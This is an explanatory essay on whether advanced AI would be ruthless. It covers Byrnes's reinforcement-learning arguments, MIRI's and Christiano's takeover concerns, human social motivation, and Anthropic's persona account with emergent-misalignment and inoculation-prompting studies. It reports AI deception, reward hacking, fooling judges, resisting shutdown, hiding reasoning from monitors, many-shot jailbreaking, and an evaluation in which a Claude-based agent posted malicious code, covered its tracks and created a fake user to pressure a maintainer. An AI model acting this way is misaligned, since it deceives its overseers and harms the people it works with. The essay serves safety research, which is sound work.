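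In Byrnes's example, search turns the rule "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying." Suppose programmers take points off whenever a checker catches the system in a lie. If every lie gains 10 points and getting caught loses 100, lying raises the system's expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 1%, but the system still has a reason to tell any lie that the checker will miss. Similarly, a system that earns points for making someone happy might drug them.

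The last step is that imitation cannot go far beyond the human record. Our ancestors invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy, and Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be able to do similar things. Going far beyond human knowledge requires search, so either a new design that uses search will overtake language models, or developers will add search to language models. Byrnes thinks a new design is more likely, but he expects ruthlessness in both cases unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

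### Specification gaming

Much of the evidence that search is ruthless comes from the 2010s and earlier, before language models dominated the field. In "specification gaming," a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (Byrnes, 2026) retells an old case that Lehman and colleagues described in 2018. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful programs, to produce a player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The winning program played moves so far away that the opposing program crashed and lost by default.

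The case shows that search can find a loophole its designers never thought of, but not how often this happens, because people collect the surprising failures and seldom write up the runs that went as planned. It was also harmless, since the program could not affect anything outside the game. Programmers can usually patch one loophole after another until they get the behaviour they wanted, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system can foresee the patch and hide what it is doing.

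### Does hard work require a relentless goal?

*The Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published it in 2025 to set out its case for expecting human extinction. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Unexpected events keep disrupting plans, so a system that finishes a large engineering project must be good at getting around obstacles and keep trying when things go wrong. It doesn't need human-like feelings to do this.

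MIRI illustrates the argument with Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish changes its tactics at once when an opponent interferes, but nothing the opponent does will make it go easy out of mercy. If a similarly persistent AI had the goal of moving a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way would be an obstacle, like a wall. Attempts to switch the AI off or change its goal would also be obstacles.

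The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that nobody has shown that a bot trained to win in a narrow domain would start trying to win in the real world. A reader replied that MIRI's claim is that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the world as Stockfish is on the chessboard, not that a narrowly trained bot would make this leap. The author answered that all AI training is narrow to some extent, since no training environment is as complex as the real world, and asked for a better example of a goal-directed AI in a complex domain. The request is fair, because Stockfish shows what relentlessness would look like but is not evidence that training on many kinds of work produces it.

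Persistence is also different from ruthlessness. A medical researcher may spend thirty years on one disease, working around every obstacle, and never consider faking a result. MIRI accepts that persistence is good in a system with good goals. It expects bad goals for separate reasons, including its claim that present training methods shape a system's behavior without reliably shaping its goals.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

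Pessimists have also used a more abstract argument to link capability with goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes the view that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed because of "coherence arguments". These usually start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. According to the argument, if capable agents avoid losing money this way, they will behave as though they were maximising expected utility.

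The philosopher Adam Bales examined this reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails. One gap is that an agent might break the rules of expected utility theory, for example by being unable to rank two very different careers, and still protect itself from a series of bad swaps. It can do this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up.

Maximising expected utility would not make an agent ruthless anyway. If a utility function gives a score of 1 to every future in which the agent never lies and 0 to every other future, the agent that maximises it will be scrupulously honest.

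Byrnes's argument survives Bales's criticism because it does not depend on the AI being a perfect maximiser. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, he accepts that a system may make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, or want something other than its reward. He calls such a system a ruthless sociopath because it has no concern for people for their own sake. He therefore doesn't think that wanting many things at once would make an AI safer. A system that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

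### Search with scruples

The goal of a search can include scruples. A navigation app can look for the fastest route that avoids toll roads, and a planner could look for the best plan that deceives nobody. Byrnes agrees that this is possible. He thinks human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, and that social instincts stop most people from being ruthless. He says that a way to build something similar into a machine "probably exists", and he is trying to find it.

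He therefore assumes that nobody yet knows how to give a powerful search algorithm scruples. The navigation app can avoid toll roads because somebody has marked them on the map. Nobody has a comparable way to mark honesty or kindness, so programmers have to reward something they can measure. If they reward the system whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button, it could get more reward by kidnapping the supervisor's children and demanding that the supervisor keep pressing it.

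Programmers could also have another AI model judge the system's behaviour. But a strong search for high scores tends to find inputs that fool the judge. In 2015, researchers searched for the images that an image classifier would score highest, and found bizarre patterns. A penalty for straying far from familiar cases would help, but Byrnes points out that it would also discourage the inventive plans that people want such systems for.

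A commenter on Byrnes's dialogue suggested a more hopeful possibility. A planner scores its predictions using concepts it has learned, and these could include loyalty and promise-keeping. Planners are also prone to choosing plans that look good only because of a mistake in their picture of the world. Developers must fix this problem to get a useful system, and the commenter thought the same fix might make social goals robust. It might, but when a plan depends on a mistake about how much weight a bridge can bear, the bridge collapses and the system can learn from that. A plan that depends on a distorted idea of loyalty may succeed by the system's own standard, so the system gets no sign that anything is wrong.

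Another commenter argued that scheming might not be worthwhile for an AI, because chances to cheat unnoticed could be rare, penalties could be high, and keeping up a false story takes effort. The commenter added that humans evolved under similar pressure to seem like good allies, and most did not become sociopaths. Byrnes replied that it is easy to keep two stories in mind, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, which a machine might not share. He also argued that a ruthless agent can copy whatever a sincere one does for as long as that works, so training would at best be neutral between the two and would more likely favour the ruthless one.

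Byrnes's point about copying assumes that overseers see only behaviour. If they could read an AI's motives directly, it could not fool them just by imitating a sincere agent's actions. Byrnes doubts that this would solve the problem, because he expects that overseers would find scheming, training a new model the same way would produce it again, and penalising the visible signs would teach the model to hide its thoughts. This is a reasonable warning about using a tool for reading motives carelessly, but developers who could reliably detect scheming could also compare training methods and drop the ones that caused it.

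Byrnes accepts that ruthless AIs would cooperate under laws and markets for as long as it benefited them. He expects them to stop when they become numerous and capable enough to take over, because none of them would have any reason beyond self-interest to spare us.

### Is there a third explanation?

Several readers asked why search and imitation should be the only ways to do impressive things. Byrnes answered that conventional programming is another, but he doesn't believe it leads to superintelligence. If another general approach looked promising, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That he hasn't is some evidence against such an approach, but this reasoning depends on researchers already having thought of every approach that would work.

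One reader proposed having a language model think about a problem for a very long time, write up its best and most decent work, and train the next model on the result. Byrnes replied that the write-ups would contain mistakes and that training on them would make the next model more confident in those mistakes. He expects many rounds of this to produce nonsense. But the outcome depends on whether each model is better than the last at noticing errors. In mathematics, for example, a program can check a proof, so errors need not build up.

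A more serious weakness is that real systems combine search and imitation. Even if those are the only two sources of ability, an AI could get its skill from both, and nothing so far shows that its character would come from search. Byrnes needs a reason to think that search would eventually outweigh imitation.

### The sealed box

He explains that reason with a thought experiment in the comments. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and leaves them there for the equivalent of thousands of years. No new human text reaches them, so they have to produce every new idea themselves. When the box is opened, will the models have made progress comparable to human progress since 30,000 BC?

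Byrnes doubts it would be enough for the models to store their discoveries as notes and textbooks and read them before each task. He imagines a series of capable adults trying to invent linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, which none of them has seen before. Each works for an hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because it takes more than an hour to learn so many connected ideas well enough to add to them.

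The models would therefore have to keep changing their own parameters as they learned, and they would need a test for which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. Byrnes concludes that the test must be whether an idea works, which introduces a search for outcomes. Over the centuries, more of each model would come from this process and less from human text, until it lost the decency it had learned from people.

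One reader objected that this is a complaint about poor imitation. People invented writing and science, so a perfect imitator of people would too, while keeping their social instincts. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe before the month and after it, but not the way Joe changes in between. In his view, a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings of it, but would not learn how to learn well enough to create a new field.

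Language models have nevertheless begun to make discoveries. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses their recent mathematical results, including one on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Byrnes observes that mathematicians who know the background can understand such results quickly, using concepts they already have, whereas a teenager might need many years to reach the frontier of number theory. The results show that models trained on human text can do more than repeat it. No experiment has tested Byrnes's claim, which is about building one new field on top of another for centuries.

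Even if search is needed to pick out good ideas, it doesn't have to be the only influence on a model. One moderately optimistic commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" from language models at more than 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence. The commenter suggested repeating character training, which teaches a model to act on a set of good traits, for as long as the model kept learning, so that character training's share of the total would never shrink to nothing.

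Byrnes found the idea interesting but doubted it would work. He argued that character training works now because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everybody who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would make it a liar. The further a model moves from the patterns in human text, the less reason we have to expect character training to have its usual effect. This is a good reason not to rely on current methods for a system that has been learning alone for centuries. It is much less worrying for a model that has gone only a little beyond what people know, and such a model might help find better methods.

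### More reinforcement learning in language models

Developers now heavily use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, for instance by running a model's code. Byrnes estimates that it takes up perhaps 20% of training computation, and says it could be over half. He still attributes most of the models' abilities to imitation.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a system acting at random has one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of completing a task, pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Companies pay for the last 10 bits because they turn a useless product into a valuable one.

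A commenter on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* objected that counting bits is a poor way to judge a model's motives. Storing facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, takes a great deal of information, while changing a model's goals might take very little. Byrnes mostly agreed, and added that pretraining also teaches behaviour that resembles having goals, since a model that has read "I'm cold" predicts that the speaker will put on a coat. But if a small change can alter a model's goals, his calculation is only weak evidence that imitation will keep shaping its character.

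The growth of reinforcement learning makes it more likely that language models themselves will go far beyond human knowledge, contrary to his guess that a different design will get there first. But it also fits his prediction that more search will dilute the decency models learn from people. He thinks today's models are sometimes ruthless, and sees it as a bad sign that comparatively little reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems. He does not know how fast the dilution happens.

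There is a danger of explaining too much this way. If imitation gets the credit whenever a model behaves well and reinforcement learning gets the blame whenever it cheats, no behaviour can count against the theory. When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that would at least confuse him:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and got a system that was not psychopathic.
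- He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning had made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model was still not psychopathic.
- He might be confused if decent models could do things that were astronomically improbable for the same models before reinforcement learning.

Mathematical discoveries by well-behaved models would meet any of these conditions only if someone also showed that the ability came from reinforcement learning and not from pretraining.

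### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano thinks the danger could come much sooner. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

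*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, both worry that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation in which an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When one of the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent covered its tracks and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

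The agent treated the maintainer much as MIRI's imaginary AI would treat someone standing on the hill. But human fraudsters also use fake supporters, and Claude could have learned this from text about them. So the incident is better evidence that current training fails to prevent ruthless conduct than that search caused it.

Christiano's worry needs fewer assumptions than Byrnes's argument. It requires only that a gap between scoring well and helping remains when systems become powerful enough to exploit it, not that imitation has a ceiling or that all human influence eventually disappears. Developers can narrow that gap. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which models game their scores, to help for the next few generations of models. But he does not think that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting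 people control a superintelligence.

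## Socially embedded motivation in humans, and whether it carries over

Most people are not ruthless, although Byrnes thinks their brains rely on the same kind of search that he fears in machines. Whatever restrains people might also restrain an advanced AI, as the social baseline assumes, but that depends on what the restraint is.

### Values, regard and enforcement

People who call human motivation "socially embedded" can mean three things. One is that people learn values from a community, as when a child grows up believing that bribery is wrong. Another is that people care how others regard them, and so feel pride, shame and a wish to be liked. The third is that people behave well because courts, auditors and employers watch them and punish misconduct.

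People can care about others' regard in different ways. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) take up Adam Smith's distinction between wanting a good reputation and feeling that one should behave in a certain way. Someone who cared only about reputation would have a motive to appear to follow norms, but none to follow them when no one is watching. Theriault and colleagues focus on the feeling of obligation to meet others' expectations without hoping for any reward, which they call "a sense of should".

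Suppose a customs officer refuses bribes because she thinks they are wrong, because she would be ashamed if her colleagues found out, and because auditors check her accounts. Then a coup makes her governor of a province that has no courts, newspapers or auditors, so she no longer has to fear punishment. She may want people's good opinion as much as ever, but everyone around her depends on her favour and praises whatever she does. Only her belief that bribes are wrong still holds her back, and she would lack even that if her community had taught her that a governor should enrich her family.

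The social baseline is an assumption about motives, so it covers learned values and concern for what others think, but not enforcement. An AI that behaved well only because people could switch it off would fit the optimiser baseline just as well. Enforcement would also constrain an AI less if it were much more powerful than its overseers, just as it constrains a governor less than a customs officer.

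### Approval reward

Byrnes explains human restraint mainly by people's concern for how others regard them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part that genes specify in detail. The second part contains innate drives, such as those that make food pleasant and injury painful. These drives act like the reward function in reinforcement learning. He believes some of them are social, and calls one of these approval reward.

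Suppose a man is talking with his friend Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other. He feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day for most people, and thinks it makes them proud of following norms even when nobody is watching.

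Approval reward responds to a person's thoughts as well as his conduct. His friends cannot read his mind, but the reward circuit in his brain has access to his plans, so even thinking about doing something shameful can feel bad. By contrast, if a programmer gave a robot an ordinary reward by secretly pressing a button whenever he noticed it following the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would come to want to be noticed following the rules.

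The biology behind this is speculative. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) traces compassion, spite and much of norm-following to a hypothesized circuit of neuron groups. A reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) also doubted that approval reward could explain why people punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and someone must have started punishing before onlookers saw it that way.

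Byrnes replied that anger can begin for other reasons. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth is urging their parents to order sushi, Alice may start treating Beth as an enemy because Beth is making her evening worse. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can then please her by getting angry at somebody who does what Doris dislikes. The reader found this plausible, although Byrnes had not worked out how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy.

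### Six intuitions that rest on approval

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes uses approval reward to explain six disagreements between alignment pessimists and most people. In each, most people's intuitions fit a mind that has this drive, while the pessimists are describing a mind without it.

Most people think it is normal for goals to change over the years, but pessimists expect an AI that wants to cure cancer to make sure it keeps wanting this until it succeeds. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, who may well admire someone for changing. He grants that wanting to impress particular people in the future can still lead someone to protect their present goals.

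People also distinguish their real desires from urges. Someone can want a sweet and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they enjoyed it. Byrnes traces these wishes about desires mainly to approval reward. He expects an AI without it to reflect on its desires and just get better at satisfying them. Müller and Cannon thought a very intelligent Go program might question its goal. If Byrnes is right, people find that easy to imagine partly because their own reflection differs from that of an AI without approval reward.

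Helpfulness and deference also seem natural to most people. Christiano has said that if we were trying to help some creatures and they really disliked our way of helping, normal people would say we should try another way. Byrnes agrees, and thinks approval reward is the reason. A machine without approval reward would lack that reason to care whether the creatures objected.

Most people are suspicious of anyone who pursues an unusual plan purely for its distant results. Byrnes argues that even ordinary long-term plans usually bring immediate approval. Someone saving for a car feels proud today, and tells friends about the plan or imagines telling them. When outsiders cannot see where the approval comes from, they tend to suspect a hidden motive. Byrnes gives the example of earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate the money. People who first hear of it often assume that the donor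 really wants the salary and status. By contrast, pessimists expect an AI to routinely take unpopular steps towards distant goals.

People who live in well-run countries expect norms and institutions to be stable. Byrnes thinks they are stable because about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself. For example, a family with a burglar alarm has to trust the company that sold it, the installer and whoever vouched for them. If all these people were constantly looking for a safe chance to steal, more checks would not help, because the checkers would be doing the same.

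A made-up example shows how much this could matter. If 1% of officials are corrupt and a fraud needs three officials picked at random to cooperate, the chance that all three are willing is one in a million. If half are corrupt, it is one in eight. The real contrast is smaller because corrupt officials find each other, but a society can still cope with a few people who lack scruples much more easily than with many. Byrnes's 99% is a rough figure for people, not a measurement. He expects that, by default, none of the future AIs he has in mind will care about norms for their own sake.

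The last disagreement is about whether it is strange to treat other people as mere resources. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes someone without social drives who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream. This person learns what Ahmed wants and that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people would also feel some sympathy or scorn for Ahmed, or some urge to copy him. Understanding other minds does not produce these feelings, since hunters and soldiers use that understanding to kill.

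These six explanations make sense of the culture clash without showing which side is right about AI, as Byrnes acknowledges.

### Appropriateness without reward

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give social norms an even more basic role, without relying on reward. In their model, a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The brain answers by predicting how the pattern will continue, much as a language model continues a text, and the person acts on the prediction.

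Most of the process is automatic. Leibo and colleagues borrow an example from Railton about Martha, who is staying overnight with an old friend. Martha helps herself to food from the fridge, but it doesn't occur to her to read her friend's diaries, although she would enjoy them more than the short stories she picks and would probably not be caught.

The theory defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Preferences arise from the same process. For example, someone whose friends often praise them for eating vegetables may come to think of themselves as a vegetarian, and then news of a sale on meat has no effect on them.

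People belong to several groups, so their preferences need not fit a single scale. In one of the paper's examples, someone prefers a beach holiday to mountain climbing as a health-conscious person, climbing to a cultural tour as an adventurous person, and the tour to the beach as an intellectual. No single set of scores for the three holidays fits all these preferences. The person decides by following one identity on each occasion.

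Byrnes treats approval as something people want, whereas Leibo and colleagues argue that past approval shapes people's predictions, and that people need not want approval when they act. This matters for AI because a language model already works by prediction, so on Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness it has much of the machinery that makes people behave acceptably. They give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers in 2016 thought it would be hard to write a reward function for this, but a language model can be told to act as a human caretaker would. Leibo and colleagues expect such a system to fail by forgetting which role it is playing, not by ignoring side effects.

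The theory is easier to accept as a description of everyday manners than as a forecast about AI. Its model of the brain is meant as a useful way of thinking, not as a claim about how people really are. The theory is also explicit that appropriate behaviour can be wicked, since slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. The new governor could ask what a person like her does in a situation like this and conclude from the example of earlier governors that she should take the bribes.

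### Knowledge and values that evolved together

Heylighen traces human values to natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise weed out by killing the animal. Evolution added more of these internal guides over time, from pain and fear to social norms. Heylighen argues that knowledge developed alongside them for the same purpose, because animals needed to perceive what mattered to their survival. He concludes that values are built into evolved intelligence from the start.

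This explains why animals have values, but not why any of them should be kind. A bat's hearing picks out prey, obstacles and open space. The bat's knowledge and values fit together closely, yet it has no concern for the insects it eats.

Heylighen does not think AI inherits such drives. He says current systems have "acquired preferences" but no values of their own. He finds this reassuring because he traces the desire to dominate to the same evolutionary history as those drives. Animals that competed for food developed pecking orders, and the same instinct led would-be Roman emperors and medieval kings to fight over thrones. Developers, by contrast, select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive.

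If the evolutionary account is right, a machine without evolved drives would lack both a lust for power and the evolved feelings that restrain people. It might still seek power as a means to another goal. Heylighen replies that an AI could never list every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to meteorites, and that even chess has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves. But chess programs beat every human player without examining them all, and an agent can remove an obstacle it has noticed without listing the rest.

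### Reasons to expect it to carry over

Before AI, humans were the only known beings with general intelligence, and nearly all of them had social motives. This is some evidence that general intelligence comes with social motives, but everyone alive inherited those motives from the same ancestors, so humanity is closer to one independent example than to eight billion.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry sets out the domestication argument in an essay for Human Progress, drawing on a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, who fears that competition between companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which favours selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think the process is more like animal breeding, because human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and prefer cooperative, friendly and obedient ones.

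Boudry accepts that this could break down. AI systems might "go feral" if they escaped human control and copied themselves, and he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI for that reason. It would also be reckless to let robots fight for control of a factory and allow the winners to multiply, a scenario Pedro Domingos has imagined. Outside such cases, Boudry sees no reason for an AI to develop a drive to survive. He suggests giving it goals that apply only while it is running, plus a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets its reward to zero.

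A selfish AI is less likely if AI development resembles breeding than if it resembles blind evolution, because customers do not want a selfish AI. But breeders select for behaviour they can see. Suppose cooperation benefits an AI in 95% of situations and training rewards it there. Byrnes warns against concluding that the AI will also cooperate in the other 5%. People often cooperate in such cases, but he attributes this to their social drives. Dogs also descend from social animals, so their breeders could build on existing social drives, and a dog cannot work out that it should act tame until its owner is helpless. A sufficiently capable AI might work this out, and Boudry's rule would then deter only the resistance that somebody detects.

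Boudry also repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that there is already an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer, namely women. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence always brings a desire for domination. But women have social instincts, so we can infer little from their example about a machine that lacks them.

### Reasons to doubt it

Many psychologists think people are born with mental mechanisms for handling norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes these as mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If this view is right, living among people would not be enough to socialise a machine that lacked these mechanisms.

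Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution. This account makes the social baseline more plausible, because a machine might also acquire from culture what people do. But a child who learns norms from other people's approval must already care about approval, or about something that comes with it, and the machine would need some equivalent.

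Psychopathy, or sociopathy as Byrnes calls it, shows that people can be intelligent without the usual social feelings. Byrnes describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who went on to head research at a major American university and held powerful government posts. He also says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others ended up teaching them to fake empathy better. The story about his boss is one anecdote, and his explanation of the condition, unusually low bodily arousal, is a guess. Still, people with little conscience can clearly plan, persuade and run organisations, so great ability does not require a conscience.

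People can also have some social motives without others. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others but a very strong wish to be liked. An AI might likewise crave approval without caring about the people who give it.

Approval reward may have evolved in people to make up for poor planning. A perfect planner could win allies by being agreeable only when it was useful. Young people often fail to foresee the benefits of being agreeable, much as people who cannot feel pain neglect their injuries even when they know the danger. Byrnes thinks wanting to fit in for its own sake solves this problem for humans. A machine that planned better would need this drive less, so training it to succeed would be less likely to produce it.

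Human decency has also developed among people of roughly equal power. A few ordinary people together can overpower the strongest person alive, and everyone is vulnerable while asleep. Absolute rulers come closer to escaping these limits, and many of them have murdered rivals and started wars. Human instincts and a human upbringing therefore do not guarantee good conduct. But the struggle for a throne favours the ruthless, so the record of rulers does not show how often power would corrupt a person picked at random. Developers competing to build the most capable AI may also favour ruthless systems, or they may favour friendly ones because customers like them.

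### What a designer would have to reproduce

To give an AI approval reward, a designer would need a reward that responds to what the system is thinking, but almost all reinforcement-learning agents in the research literature have rewards that depend on outward behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to program approval reward, and Byrnes adds that researchers have not fully worked out the human version. Even a faithful copy might behave differently in a machine that did not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people. Companies might also leave it out if it made their products less competitive.

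The designer would also have to decide whose approval counts. A system that seeks the approval of whoever is using it may become a flatterer, and Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged some users in paranoid or suicidal thinking. People can also change whose approval they imagine. One reader of Byrnes's essay described replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character. The reader then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and later hardly reacted to the deaths of loved ones. An AI able to rewrite its own mind could presumably change whose approval it seeks more thoroughly than a person can.

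Some human drives would be better left out of an advanced AI. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people have an innate drive to feel feared, which would be especially undesirable in a superintelligence. He is also strongly concerned that approval reward would not work in an advanced AI, though he says he has no proof that it can't.

Leibo and colleagues propose teaching an AI the norms of each setting without copying an instinct. Users and communities would express approval or disapproval of what the AI does, and developers would use these sanctions to train it. The methods for this already exist, and a comedy-writing app could learn different manners from those of an AI tutor for small children. The system would learn what people approve of, and they could keep correcting it for as long as they were able to, but its behaviour might change once nobody was in a position to object.

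## Human-like values from human text: the persona account of language models

A designer might not need to build social motives into a language model if the model has already learned them from human writing. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explore this possibility in their persona selection model. They compare a language model to an author who can write many different characters, and treat an AI assistant as one of those characters. They credit the idea to earlier writers, but state it more fully, survey the evidence and discuss what it might leave out.

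### How training selects a character

A language model can act as a crude assistant with no training beyond pretraining. A developer can write the opening of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, then let the model write the assistant's next line. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, so that a helpful answer became the most likely continuation.

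Anthropic's researchers call the character that users talk to the Assistant, to distinguish it from the network that generates its text. In their account, a pretrained model implicitly contains many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example acts as evidence about which character the Assistant is. If developers reward a patient answer, hypotheses that predict patience gain weight relative to the others. Post-training still leaves a range of possible characters, and a conversation can shift the weights again. A user who pastes in many examples of the Assistant granting harmful requests can sometimes get it to grant another, because the examples suggest a character who always complies.

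Invented numbers can illustrate how much a single training example could matter. Suppose a model gives 98% of its weight to a conscientious Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The conscientious character would slip a security flaw into a customer's program once in 1,000 times, and the malicious one would do so half the time. Training on one example with an unrequested flaw would then raise the malicious character's weight from 2% to about 91%. If the customer had asked for the flaw, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters would have supplied it equally often, and the split would have stayed at 98% to 2%.

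Networks don't literally do this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as reweighting of this kind. But the idea leads them to give developers unusual advice about which answers to reward. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep certain instructions secret. The assistant could say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the secret, but rewarding the first, which is false, would favour a character who lies.

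Some of the evidence for Anthropic's claim that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" comes from Claude models that spoke as if they were human. One, in charge of a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. Another, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, so the models were probably drawing on human characters. But an assistant could learn to talk like a human without acquiring any scruples, so experiments that change an assistant's conduct are more informative about its motives.

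### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) and found that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. This fine-tuning affected models about as strongly whether or not they had been given safety training.

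In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) ran the insecure-code experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on secure code.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
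| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models became much less aligned after training on insecure code. The controls show that fine-tuning itself caused part of the drop in the two Qwen models. Qwen3 lost 32 points after training on insecure code and 11 after training on secure code.

According to the persona account, the result occurs because training on such answers strengthens the versions of the Assistant that would be likely to write them. Someone who puts flaws into a customer's code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training strengthens malicious versions. The same reasoning applies to a harmless case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth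 century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states.

If this explanation is right, training on the same flawed code should do less harm when somebody has asked for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removing it afterwards. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave almost no misaligned answers elsewhere. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a very similar instruction that left out the error did not. A separate study with the same main title (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that requesting an unwanted behaviour during training made models learn less of it in four settings, without much loss of useful abilities.

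These results fit the persona account, but a simpler mechanism might also produce them. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. Speaking Spanish is unrelated to a person's morals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change broadly. However, telling a protected model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although the instruction doesn't ask for malice.

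### Could the account have explained the opposite result?

A commenter on Anthropic's post objected that the account explains results only after they are known. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not wicked. The commenter argued that if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said the models had correctly inferred that the programmer was incompetent but well-meaning.

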